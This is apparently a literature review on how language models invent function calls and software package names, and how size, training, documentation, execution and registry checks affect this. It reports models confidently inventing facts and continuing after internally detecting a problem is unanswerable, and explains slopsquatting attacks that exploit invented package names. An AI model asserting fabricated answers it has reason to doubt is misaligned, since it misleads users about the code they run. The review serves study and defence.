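The argument also doesn't show that models have to hallucinate, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a lookup table would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to every question it didn't contain. They prove that a model without errors can't also be well calibrated in their sense. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but later training can make it less calibrated.

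### How much a model can store

A model may not retain even the functions that appear in its training data, though larger models should retain more of them. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Later estimates range from 2 to 4 bits, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model has plenty of room for function signatures. If a name and its arguments take 200 bits, a million functions need 200 million bits, or 100 million parameters, which is under 2% of the model. The remaining parameters have to hold everything else the model knows, but raw capacity doesn't look like the main obstacle.

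Too little repetition in training is a more likely cause of invented API calls. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can hold grows linearly with its size, but models memorised almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes over the facts. A function that appears ten times or fewer is far below either level, unless documentation and tutorials elsewhere in the training data make up the difference.

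Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured size and frequency together. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate and relevant the references were. For 16 dense models, with 1B to 405B parameters, they fitted the curve

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the result between 0 and 1. The curve accounts for 60% of the variance, most of it due to size.

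They explain the shape of the curve in terms of signal and noise. A model has to store far more facts than its hidden states have dimensions, so the facts overlap, and recalling one causes interference from others. The overlaps are smaller in a larger model, so it can recall facts with a weaker signal. Facts that appear often in training have a stronger signal, so even a small model can recall them. Consistent with this, the papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, while those that the 405B base model recalled had a median of 806.

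When the training signal is too weak, models fill in a template. Qwen3 8B produced 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. A function name invented by combining `get`, `latest` and `details` seems to follow the same pattern.

Smith and colleagues studied references, so their curve may not apply to code. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, although the other authors validated it independently. CloudAPIBench allows a rough comparison. If the curve has the right shape for code, each tenfold increase in model size should add the same amount to the log-odds of a valid call, ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)], where *q* is the share of valid calls. For the references, the amount is 1.48. Between the smallest and largest DeepSeekCoder models, it is 1.5 for medium-frequency functions and 1.6 for rare ones. In the other three model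 families, it ranges from 1.0 to 2.1, and the values for medium-frequency and rare functions are close within each family.

Model size seems to help with rare functions about as much as with medium-frequency ones, but rare functions start much lower on the curve. Medium-frequency functions gain the most percentage points because they are in the middle of the curve, where it is steepest. Frequent functions gain less than the curve predicts in every model family, perhaps because many of their remaining failures have little to do with memory.

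If DeepSeekCoder's trend continued, a model would need nearly 2 trillion parameters to get 90% of the rare calls right. This extrapolates a long way from two models, but Smith and colleagues found a similar problem with references. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Looking up one short specification takes much less compute than training a model that large.

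### Newer models and changing libraries

CloudAPIBench tested models from 2024 or earlier. Current models do well on popular libraries, and recent studies have mostly turned to functions that change between versions. A call can exist in one version of a library but not in the next, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the version the project uses.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. With no tools and no time to reason, the models had to complete calls in real code, name functions from a description, and recall full signatures. GPT-5.5 averaged 92% on functions that stayed the same in every version and 86% on those that were added, removed or altered. Qwen3.5 397B scored 80% and 69%.

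The benchmark includes three sizes of Qwen3.5, from 35B to 397B. The larger models score higher overall, but all three lose nearly the same amount of accuracy with each newer version of the library, while their scores on stable functions stay flat. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to training that mixes text about all versions, and found that the models' knowledge cutoffs don't explain it. Another possible reason is that less code exists for newer versions, which would make the decline another effect of training frequency.

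Stating the required version in the prompt brought no improvement. Adding a description of the function, with its name removed, raised the share of correct calls by 10 to 20 percentage points, partly because unfinished code often doesn't show which function its author meant.

When the models chose the wrong function, they rarely picked one from another version. They either used a different real function or invented one. Both mistakes remained substantial in Qwen3.5 397B, though they declined from one GPT generation to the next. The models confused versions more with arguments. When they recalled signatures, generally 6% to 14% of the arguments belonged to another version, and 7% to 42% had never existed in any version. Some of these may be valid, since certain functions accept arguments that their signatures don't list. Even so, Cipollone and colleagues' conclusion that models confuse versions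 rather than fabricate seems too strong for function arguments.

These scores aren't comparable with the 39% that GPT-4o reached on rare cloud functions. PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy are among the most common libraries in public Python code, so LibEvoBench mostly tests current models on libraries that appeared often in their training data. Repeating CloudAPIBench with 2026 models would be a better test of how they handle rare functions.

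### Reading documentation

Many coding assistants can now search documentation. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that this helps most when the model can't identify which function to use, which matches the results for rare calls. Cipollone and colleagues object that a model searches only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and it doesn't recognize an outdated habit as a gap. Nothing prompts it to search if the old call still runs.

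Having the right documentation doesn't guarantee correct code either. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after the models were trained, and asked the models for a working example of each. With only a short note about the change, 75% of the answers made some use of the new API, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66%, so roughly 62% of all answers both used the new API and ran. StarCoder2 did better with its specifications, but it only had to complete one line.

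Larger models in this study were more likely to adopt a change, but their code didn't reliably run more often. On modified functions, CodeLlama's success rate with documentation was 60% at 7B, 14% at 13B and 63% at 34B. Ashik and colleagues report that modified functions were the hardest kind of change, and suggest that what the models learned in training conflicts with the new documentation. Much of that difficulty comes from CodeLlama 13B's results. Without them, the average success rate is about 63% for both modified and entirely new functions. Although the study is recent, it tested older models, the newest being GPT-4o mini and small versions of DeepSeek-R1.

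### Running the code

Executing a call to a nonexistent function produces an error, which the model can use to try again. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps, using 328 problems that each require a specific version of a library. A model that failed received the error from one visible test and made another attempt. Scores came from separate hidden tests.

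| Model | First attempt | With error feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 34% | 68% |

OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but their names suggest an order of size. The full model scores 15 points higher than the smallest on the first attempt, but no higher after feedback. This is what we would expect if the smaller models mainly lacked information about the library, since the error message supplies some of it. But the feedback may have been unusually informative. In one example, GPT-4o-mini used an outdated argument of a plotting function, and the test's error message named the two arguments that had replaced it.

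Misra and colleagues also gave software agents a sandbox for running code. Success rates rose substantially for every model they tried, whichever search tool the agent had.

Running code doesn't expose every outdated call, because libraries often keep old functions working for years. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored the same answers with and without credit for outdated calls. One adapted model passed 74% of the migration tasks when these calls counted as correct and 45% when they didn't.

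Other tools check the code before it runs. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) looks up each name in the library's documentation. In its example, a model patching an Android audio function invented the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which a lookup detects at once. General-purpose checkers are less dependable. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* found nonexistent library features in 8% to 40% of responses from six mostly older models, and its tools caught 14% to 85% of them, depending on the model and the benchmark. Python often determines an object's type only when the program runs, so a checker can't always tell which functions the object should have.

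Agents can also get their tool calls wrong, for instance by relying on something that isn't in their environment. *StateMirror* (2026) studied 4,398 runs of coding agents and built a checker that compares each proposed call with the state of the environment. Its feedback corrected 95% of the invalid calls before they ran, and tasks took 16% less time.

Invented API calls become a minor problem when an agent can freely try out an unfamiliar API. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) tested models on working out what a function does by running it, and classified the failures of the three strongest, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash. Over 90% of the failures came from too little exploration or from faulty reasoning. The models seldom tried inputs that might have disproved their first idea.

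## Packages that models invent unprompted

A model has to remember or look up package names, just as it does function names, but a wrong package name can do more harm. A call to a nonexistent function only stops the program, while an invented package name also allows slopsquatting, in which an attacker publishes malicious code under that name.

Most measurements of how often models invent packages unprompted build on *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), who collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, and the rest were tasks that Llama 2 70B wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of these names were missing from PyPI or npm. The average rate of missing names was 5.2% for OpenAI's three commercial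 models and 21.7% for the open models.

We can't infer much about scale from that gap, because OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models. But the study also includes three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama. The table shows the share of package names that don't exist, both among all the names collected and among those in install commands that the models included in their code.

| Model | Python, all names | Python, install commands | JavaScript, all names | JavaScript, install commands |
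|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 13.6% | 26.8% | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.6% | 10.5% | 24.1% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 16.5% | 8.8% | 17.1% | 10.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.0% | 17.9% | 28.6% | 26.3% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 21.1% | 15.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |

Across all names, the rate falls steadily with size only for DeepSeek Coder in JavaScript. In Python, the smallest DeepSeek model does best, and CodeLlama does best at its middle size in both languages. In install commands, however, DeepSeek's rate falls by about two thirds from the smallest model to the largest in both languages, while CodeLlama's shows no trend. (CodeLlama's JavaScript figures rest on only 38 to 83 names per model.)

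This discrepancy may come from how Spracklen and colleagues collected most of the package names. Install commands were rare, so they also sent each model two follow-up prompts, asking which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. The instructions required the answer to start with a package name, although many tasks need nothing beyond the standard library. A model forced to answer this way may name a package it would never have put in its code. The install commands are a much smaller sample, but they are closer to what a developer would run.

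A model can also invent a smaller share of the packages it names and still produce more invented names overall. In Python, the 1.3B DeepSeek model had a lower rate of invented names than the 33B model, but it named more than twice as many packages. On the same 19,200 prompts, it produced 12,481 invented names, compared with 7,071 for the 33B model.

### Size and coding skill across eleven models

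Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust, and counted the prompts that led to at least one invented package. One of their prompt templates asks for five libraries, which gives a model several chances to invent one, so the rates they report should be higher than those for ordinary coding requests.

One study found a correlation of −0.593 between the logarithm of model size and the hallucination rate, using 33 data points, one for each model in each language. If these points were independent, the p-value would be about 0.0003. But they are not independent, because a model that invents many packages in one language tends to do so in others, as Spracklen and colleagues found for Python and JavaScript.

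Averaging each model's rates over the three languages leaves 11 points, with a correlation of about −0.74 and a p-value of about 0.01. The trend remains and looks stronger because averaging removes the differences between languages. With only 11 models, the approximate 95% interval is wide, from −0.93 to −0.25.

The trend also has clear exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B invented packages on 15.2% of prompts, compared with 22.8% for the 70B version. Other developers' versions of the same 70B model invented packages much less often than Meta's, so training can matter more than a large difference in size.

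Krishna and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.79 between the hallucination rate and scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Larger models usually score higher on HumanEval, so the effects of coding skill and size can't be separated with only 11 models.

Spracklen and colleagues showed that a model can invent far fewer packages even as its coding ability declines sharply. They retrained DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on responses from which they had removed all the invented packages. Its hallucination rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, lower than that of any OpenAI model in the study, but its HumanEval score also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

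### Five models from 2026

Churilov sent the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names in their responses. The table also includes GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study. The last column shows the share of responses with an invented name, excluding refusals and empty answers.

| Model | Both languages | Python | JavaScript | Answered prompts with an invented name |
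|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024 study) | 3.76% | 3.59% | 4.00% | |

Churilov concludes that the newer models are level with the best commercial models of 2024, and compares Haiku's 3.63% with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. But GPT-4 Turbo's figure covers only Python. All five newer models do worse in Python and better in JavaScript, so the apparent plateau comes from averaging two opposite changes.

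Even these comparisons are rough, because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from import statements and install commands, without asking the models to list packages. In Python, a module's name can differ from its package's name. Churilov corrected for about 1,157 common module names like this, but rarer ones still count as inventions, so some of the apparent decline in Python may come from correct code.

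Spracklen and colleagues published the prompts in January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower the measured rates. Churilov did not test a fresh set of prompts, so the rate on new tasks could be higher. A plateau in these figures doesn't show that the rate of invented packages has reached its minimum.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the study, invents packages at a rate within the range of the commercial models, whereas open models averaged 21.7% in 2024. It is also more than ten times as large as any open model in the earlier study, so either better training or greater size could explain the improvement.

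Claude Haiku 4.5 invented packages less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, but Haiku is the smaller model in its range. The difference per package name is only about half a percentage point, though it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

Refusals complicate this comparison. Sonnet returned no usable code for 18.8% of the prompts, compared with 1.3% for Haiku. Excluding those responses widens the gap per response from 0.4 to 1.0 points. But if most of the prompts Sonnet left unanswered needed no package, the remaining prompts would produce more package names, both real and invented. Comparing only the prompts that both models answered would be fairer.

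Models still invent more packages when the topic is obscure. Half of the prompts concern questions or packages that were popular in 2023, and the other half draw on earlier years. In the 2024 study, the recent prompts had higher rates, partly because some of the subject matter was too new for the models. In 2026 that subject matter was no longer new, but the recent prompts still had higher rates, at 5.4% against 4.8% for tasks based on package descriptions and 3.1% against 2.3% for Stack Overflow questions. This is likely because the recent set leaves out packages that were already among the most popular, so those that remain appear less often in training data.

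### Names that several models invent

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Just over half differ from a registered package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that models learn some of these names from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, and produce others by applying naming conventions too broadly. If public text uses the wrong name, a larger model could remember that name more reliably, so greater capacity wouldn't necessarily help.

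Individual models also repeat their own inventions. Spracklen and colleagues chose 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and sent each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Restricting the models to their most probable tokens didn't reduce the number of invented packages, so random sampling does not explain many of them.

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each invented by only one model. An attacker could therefore target the users of one model with a name it often repeats, or the users of several models with a name those models share.

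### Rust crates and miscounted names

Model size seems to make almost no difference in Rust, where packages are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested six model families on 2,794 tasks and found that 22.2% of crate references were invented. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was 20.4% at 0.5B parameters and 20.1% at 32B, with no significant trend across its six sizes (p = 0.912). DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had a slightly higher rate at 236B (21.9%) than at 16B (18.5%).

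However, about 45% of the cases are parts of Rust's standard library that Zheng and colleagues counted as misused external crates. Some of this code may be correct. A program that begins with `use std::thread;` can then call `thread::spawn`, but a parser that looks only at the call could mistake the standard module for a crate. Zheng and colleagues don't describe any check for such an import.

Five of the ten most frequent names also look like parsing faults, since each is the letter "t" followed by the name of a standard type.

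Miscounting alone would probably not hide a large effect of size. Suppose nine points of the 20% rate were false alarms at every size, leaving eleven points of real inventions. If the largest model had halved these inventions, its total rate would have dropped to about 15%, but the Qwen results show no such drop. The false alarms may not be constant, though, because larger models might write longer programs with more references to standard modules. The study is therefore weak evidence that larger models don't invent fewer Rust crates.

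Python studies have a similar problem. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured an average rate of 32.3% across eight models, which fell to 24.7% after recognising standard modules. Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro also vary widely between studies. Its rate was 16.2% for Rust crates in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but 4.8% for Python and JavaScript packages in Churilov's. The language may explain some of that difference, but it is larger than any difference between the five models in Churilov's study.

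### Routine requests and bait

The wording of a request can shift a single model's hallucination rate across most of the range from 0% to 100%. *Names Can Hurt* tested Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run locally, on 300 Python prompts. A detector flagged any package that was missing from PyPI or had suspicious details there, and the model could then try once more. On routine tasks, such as data processing and basic scripts, a flagged name remained after the retry in 0% to 10% of cases.

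The rate was 40% to 73% on the most adversarial prompts. Some of these prompts mentioned fictional packages, and others encouraged invention by asking for, say, the newest and most capable library for a task. Each group contained only 5 to 30 prompts, so the individual rates are imprecise. For example, a group with no failures in 20 prompts could still have a true rate of up to about 14%.

When the 8B model failed twice, the system passed the prompt to Llama 3.3 70B, which produced a clean answer in only 14 of 85 cases. This is weak evidence that size doesn't help much, because the larger model saw only prompts that the smaller one had failed, and the detector itself probably caused some of those failures.

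For example, developers install Python's main imaging library as `Pillow` but import it as `PIL`, and an unrelated package has since taken the name `PIL` on PyPI. The detector flagged `PIL` 36 times, even though importing it is correct when Pillow is installed. A larger model would probably use the same import and be flagged too.

*Names Can Hurt* reports that half of the 179 flagged names were already registered on PyPI, and treats them as dangerous lookalikes. At least 54 of these 90 flags involve the import names of well-known packages. If the names came from import statements, the code may have been fine, but an install command using them would fetch the lookalike instead of the intended package. The risk is real, but the study probably overstates how often the model invented a name that someone had already registered.

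### Planted names and spontaneous inventions compared

DeepSeek V3.2 accepted all 22 fictional npm and Rust package names in Dasu and colleagues' benchmark, but only 4.80% of the packages it named in Churilov's study were invented. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark result is a share of responses, while the 4.80% is a share of packages named, which falls with every mention of a popular real package. The closest equivalent to the benchmark's measure in Churilov's study is the share of answered prompts that led to an invented name, which was 2.7%.

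The remaining difference makes sense if spontaneous invention requires two things to happen. A nonexistent name has to come up while the model is writing, and the model has to use it rather than reject it. If *u* is the probability that such a name comes up and *a* is the probability that the model then uses it, the spontaneous rate is:

rate = *u* × *a*

When the prompt contains a planted name, a nonexistent package is always present (*u* = 1), so the benchmark directly measures how often the model accepts it (*a*). DeepSeek V3.2 accepted all 22 planted names, which is compatible with any true acceptance rate above about 87%. If it accepted names it came up with itself at the same rate, a spontaneous rate of 2.7% would mean that it produces a nonexistent name in only about 3% of answers and accepts almost all of them.

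This would also reconcile the findings on size. A larger model has memorized more real package names, so it should invent fictional ones less often, which would lower *u* and fit the trend Krishna and colleagues found. But it may be no better at rejecting a fictional name, in which case acceptance of planted names would stay high, as it does for npm and Rust names even in the largest models.

The comparison is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that a model treats package names it invents like planted ones, which may not be true. It also assumes that both studies tested the same model, although the provider's responses at the time of Churilov's run identified the model as `deepseek-v4-flash`.

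The gap in Krishna and colleagues' study was much smaller, less than a factor of two, but their spontaneous rates were far higher. The low acceptance rate in *Names Can Hurt* also suggests that near-universal acceptance isn't inevitable, even in a small model.

Models can often identify package names they have invented when asked. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B classified names from their own output with more than 75% accuracy. CodeLlama 7B tended to classify every name as valid.

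The difference also appeared when the models reviewed the packages they had named and tried again if they judged any invalid. DeepSeek's hallucination rate fell from 16.1% to 13.0%, while CodeLlama's barely changed, from 26.3% to 25.5%. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain all unprompted inventions, though self-review removed only about a fifth of them even for DeepSeek.

### What a registry check can remove

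A package registry is a more reliable source than a model for whether a package exists. A coding tool can look up every package name before it runs an install command and reject any that aren't registered. This works equally well for planted names and names the model invents unprompted, regardless of the model's size.

Tools can also supply real package names before the model writes its answer, though the model can ignore them. In the 2026 comparison of defences, retrieving package information lowered the average Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. Zheng and colleagues found little benefit in Rust, where retrieval lowered the rate by one or two points in two models and slightly raised it in a third.

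While a model is writing a package name, the decoder can block every token that could not lead to a name in the registry. If its list of registered names is complete and it recognises every place where a package name begins, the model cannot name an unregistered package. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate package hallucinations by monitoring the model during decoding.

A decoder that allows only registered package names can still produce the wrong one. If it blocks the end of an invented name, the model may finish it as the name of a different package that starts the same way. When a user asks for a fictional package, the model could then write code for another package without explanation, which is task substitution. The model may also invent functions for a package that exists. To avoid these problems, the tool would have to tell the model that the name doesn't exist and let it reconsider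 the task.

More seriously, neither a lookup nor restricted decoding can detect a name that an attacker has already registered. Spracklen and colleagues reject simple registry filters because publishing a malicious package adds its name to the list of valid ones.

### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov found that within about six months, people had published packages under 25 of 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. At least one contained malware, which npm later removed. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or ordinary developers.

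The list of names shared by all five models was accidentally public for six months, which let the study check whether publishing names affected their registration. One of these 104 names was registered in that time, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, or about 1% of each group. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the main comparison, the study could reliably detect an effect only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%.

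Because few of these invented names are registered, a lookup would currently catch nearly all of them. The remaining risk could still exceed 1% of the original risk, because an attacker can choose names that models repeat often. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of developers who followed a model's advice is unknown.

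At least 23 of the packages that the models suggested in Churilov's tests had previously contained malware, and the registries had removed them. Ten were on PyPI, where the names no longer exist, so a lookup would reject them. The other 13 are on npm, which had replaced the malware with placeholders, so a basic lookup would still find a package under each name.

Before installing a package, a coding tool could apply Krishna and colleagues' rule and reject it if it was registered after the model's knowledge cutoff. This would have caught all 25 later registrations in Churilov's study, since they came after the models had produced the names. But it would miss malicious packages registered before the cutoff, and it would block legitimate new packages that a model had found through a search.

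Other registry details can also help. In *Names Can Hurt*, a rule that flags packages with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link did as well as a trained classifier. However, the test sets contained only 2 to 12 suspicious packages per model, and an attacker could easily add a GitHub link. A list of human-reviewed packages is harder to manipulate, but someone has to keep it up to date, as Spracklen and colleagues point out.

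## What reasoning and post-training change at a given size

Hallucination rates can differ as much between models of the same size as between small and large models. The most useful comparisons are between models that share their pretraining, because they have the same number of parameters and learned mostly from the same text.

### Three versions of one 70B model

Krishna and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1 70B: Meta's own, Dracarys from Abacus.AI and Nemotron from NVIDIA. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package.

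| Version | JavaScript | Rust | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.4% | 18.0% | 25.9% | 22.8% |
| Dracarys | 20.4% | 15.4% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| Nemotron | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.8% | 1.8% |

Neither size nor Meta's pretraining, which all three versions share, can explain these gaps. Coding skill doesn't explain them either. Meta's version and Nemotron score similarly on two sets of short programming tasks (80.5% and 83.5% on HumanEval, 86.0% and 84.9% on MBPP), yet Meta's version invented packages about 13 times as often as Nemotron. When Spracklen and colleagues retrained a smaller model to invent fewer packages, its HumanEval score fell by half, but Nemotron's results suggest such a loss is avoidable.

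The difference probably comes from post-training. The study doesn't describe how the developers trained their models, so it can't show which part of the training matters. Dracarys is far better than Meta's version in Python but only slightly better in JavaScript and Rust. General caution should have helped in all three languages, so the extra training may have contained a lot of Python.

Each model's rate for a language comes from 455 prompts, but these cover only 13 tasks, each worded seven ways and repeated five times, so a single task can move the rate by nearly 8 points. A response that names no package also counts as a success, and the study doesn't report how common such responses were. The paper lists Meta's version without the "Instruct" label that the other two carry, so it may not have had Meta's own post-training, although its HumanEval score suggests that it did. Three of the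 four authors work at NVIDIA, which made the best version, so an independent repeat would be worthwhile.

### Five models of about 30B

The benchmark by Dasu and colleagues includes five models with 30B to 32B parameters, all run with 4-bit weights. The table shows how they responded to the 270 unsatisfiable requests.

| Model | Released | Hallucinations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 29% | 54% |
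| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 2024 | 37% | 48% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 2026 | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 2025 | 56% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 2025 | 68% | 14% |

The range is 39 points, slightly more than the 37 points between the averages of the small and large size groups. The worst of the five is the only one that Dasu and colleagues classify as a reasoning model. DeepSeek made it by distillation, fine-tuning a smaller model on the outputs of the larger reasoning model R1.

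Dasu and colleagues compare DeepSeek's reasoning model with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and conclude that reasoning alone does not produce refusals. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that reasoning training caused the 31-point gap, because the two models differ in other ways. DeepSeek probably started from Qwen's general-purpose 32B model, just as it started from Qwen models at smaller sizes, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder had extensive additional training on code. The published rates for this pair also combine impossible algorithms with fictional packages, so the gap could come mostly from one of these categories.

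Reasoning models don't hallucinate less on average. Among the 13 models of 14B and above, the six reasoning models hallucinated on 51% of the requests and the other seven on 43%. Rates for individual reasoning models range from 23% to 74%, so knowing that a model is a reasoning model doesn't help much in predicting its rate.

### Comparing reasoning models with their parents

A fairer test compares a reasoning model with the exact model its developers fine-tuned to make it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does this for two pairs, comparing Llama 3.3 70B with DeepSeek's distilled version of it, and Qwen2.5 32B with s1.1, a reasoning model built on it.

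AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

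The two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were trained from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their training had improved their accuracy on answerable questions. When a question lacked necessary information, they often made it up and gave a firm answer.

Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but did not make it abstain more often. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off its reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. As the limit rose, its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's model followed the same pattern, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers did, so some failures occurred after the problem had come up in the reasoning.

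Kirichenko and colleagues also tested saved versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from successive stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on preference data, which marks some answers as better than others, raised abstention for most kinds of question, though not for questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, lowered abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring rules teach models to guess, and this result provides some of the evidence missing from their argument because it compares one model before and after such rewards. However, the training data changed along with the reward, so the drop may not be due to the reward alone.

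Size had almost no effect on average abstention among Llama models from 8B to 405B. That seems to conflict with the large models' advantage on theoretical impossibilities in code, but the average may hide opposite trends. More accurate models abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions about events after the training data ends. Many of the questions also require no specialist knowledge, so a larger model's extra knowledge is of little use.

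None of the 20 datasets is about code. Questions with false premises are the closest equivalent to a planted package name, and questions with missing information are more like a faulty specification, but the 24% drop is an average over all 20 datasets and comes from only two pairs of models. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was 88% accurate on hand-labelled answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so the judge might be less accurate on answers from reasoning models.

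### Noticing a fault and continuing anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens while a model reasons about a problem that has no answer. They gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or unrealistic conditions. The prompt explicitly allowed them to answer "I don't know", and each response could use up to 10,000 tokens.

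| Model | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% |

Larger models did better within each family, but family mattered at least as much as size. Qwen3 8B abstained more often than the 14B distilled model.

When the model failed, it either invented a missing fact and calculated an answer from it, or kept reconsidering the problem until it ran out of tokens. Liu and colleagues call the second failure cognitive fixation. When they interrupted the model during such a loop and asked for an immediate answer, it correctly abstained in more than half of cases.

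Repeated interruptions give a model several chances to answer "I don't know", so this result may overstate how often the model had detected that a problem was unanswerable. In a second, more convincing test, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' hidden states to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. Its accuracy improved as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models.

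They then used the hidden states to detect when a model seemed to have recognised a fault, and intervened to encourage it to abstain. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen 7B's abstention rate from 21% to 74% and cut its average output on unanswerable problems from 4,878 tokens to 2,247. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by about 2 points.

The problems are most like theoretical impossibilities and contradictory constraints, because the fault is in the text. This kind of classifier might not work for fictional packages, since a model with no information about a name may have nothing to detect.

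### What deliberation costs MiniMax-M3

MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17 models that Dasu and colleagues tested, and it was the only one that rejected fictional npm and Rust packages about half the time. But on 28 of the 361 prompts, it reached the limit of 16,384 output tokens without giving an answer.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Unanswered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 118 | 17 | 14% |
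| Other trap requests | 152 | 3 | 2% |
| Solvable controls | 91 | 8 | 9% |

These responses contained up to 78,000 characters of coherent reasoning rather than repetitive loops, and several broke off just after the model wrote that it would give the final answer.

M3 never wrongly refused a control, but it left eight unanswered, and someone who asks for ordinary code and receives nothing is no better off than after a refusal. Its hallucination rate on the controls was 9%, the highest of any model of 80B or above, and most of that probably comes from the unanswered prompts.

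Dasu and colleagues ran the 28 prompts again with a budget of 131,072 tokens. M3 finished 23 of them, the longest after 45,977 tokens, and used the whole budget on the other five. A budget of about 46,000 tokens would therefore have been enough for all 23. Dasu and colleagues don't report how many of the 23 answers were right. When they resampled the ten prompts that the smaller MiniMax-M2.7 had failed to answer, it refused six of the nine originally labelled as degenerate output. For some unanswered prompts, therefore, the model makes a correct judgement that the user never sees.

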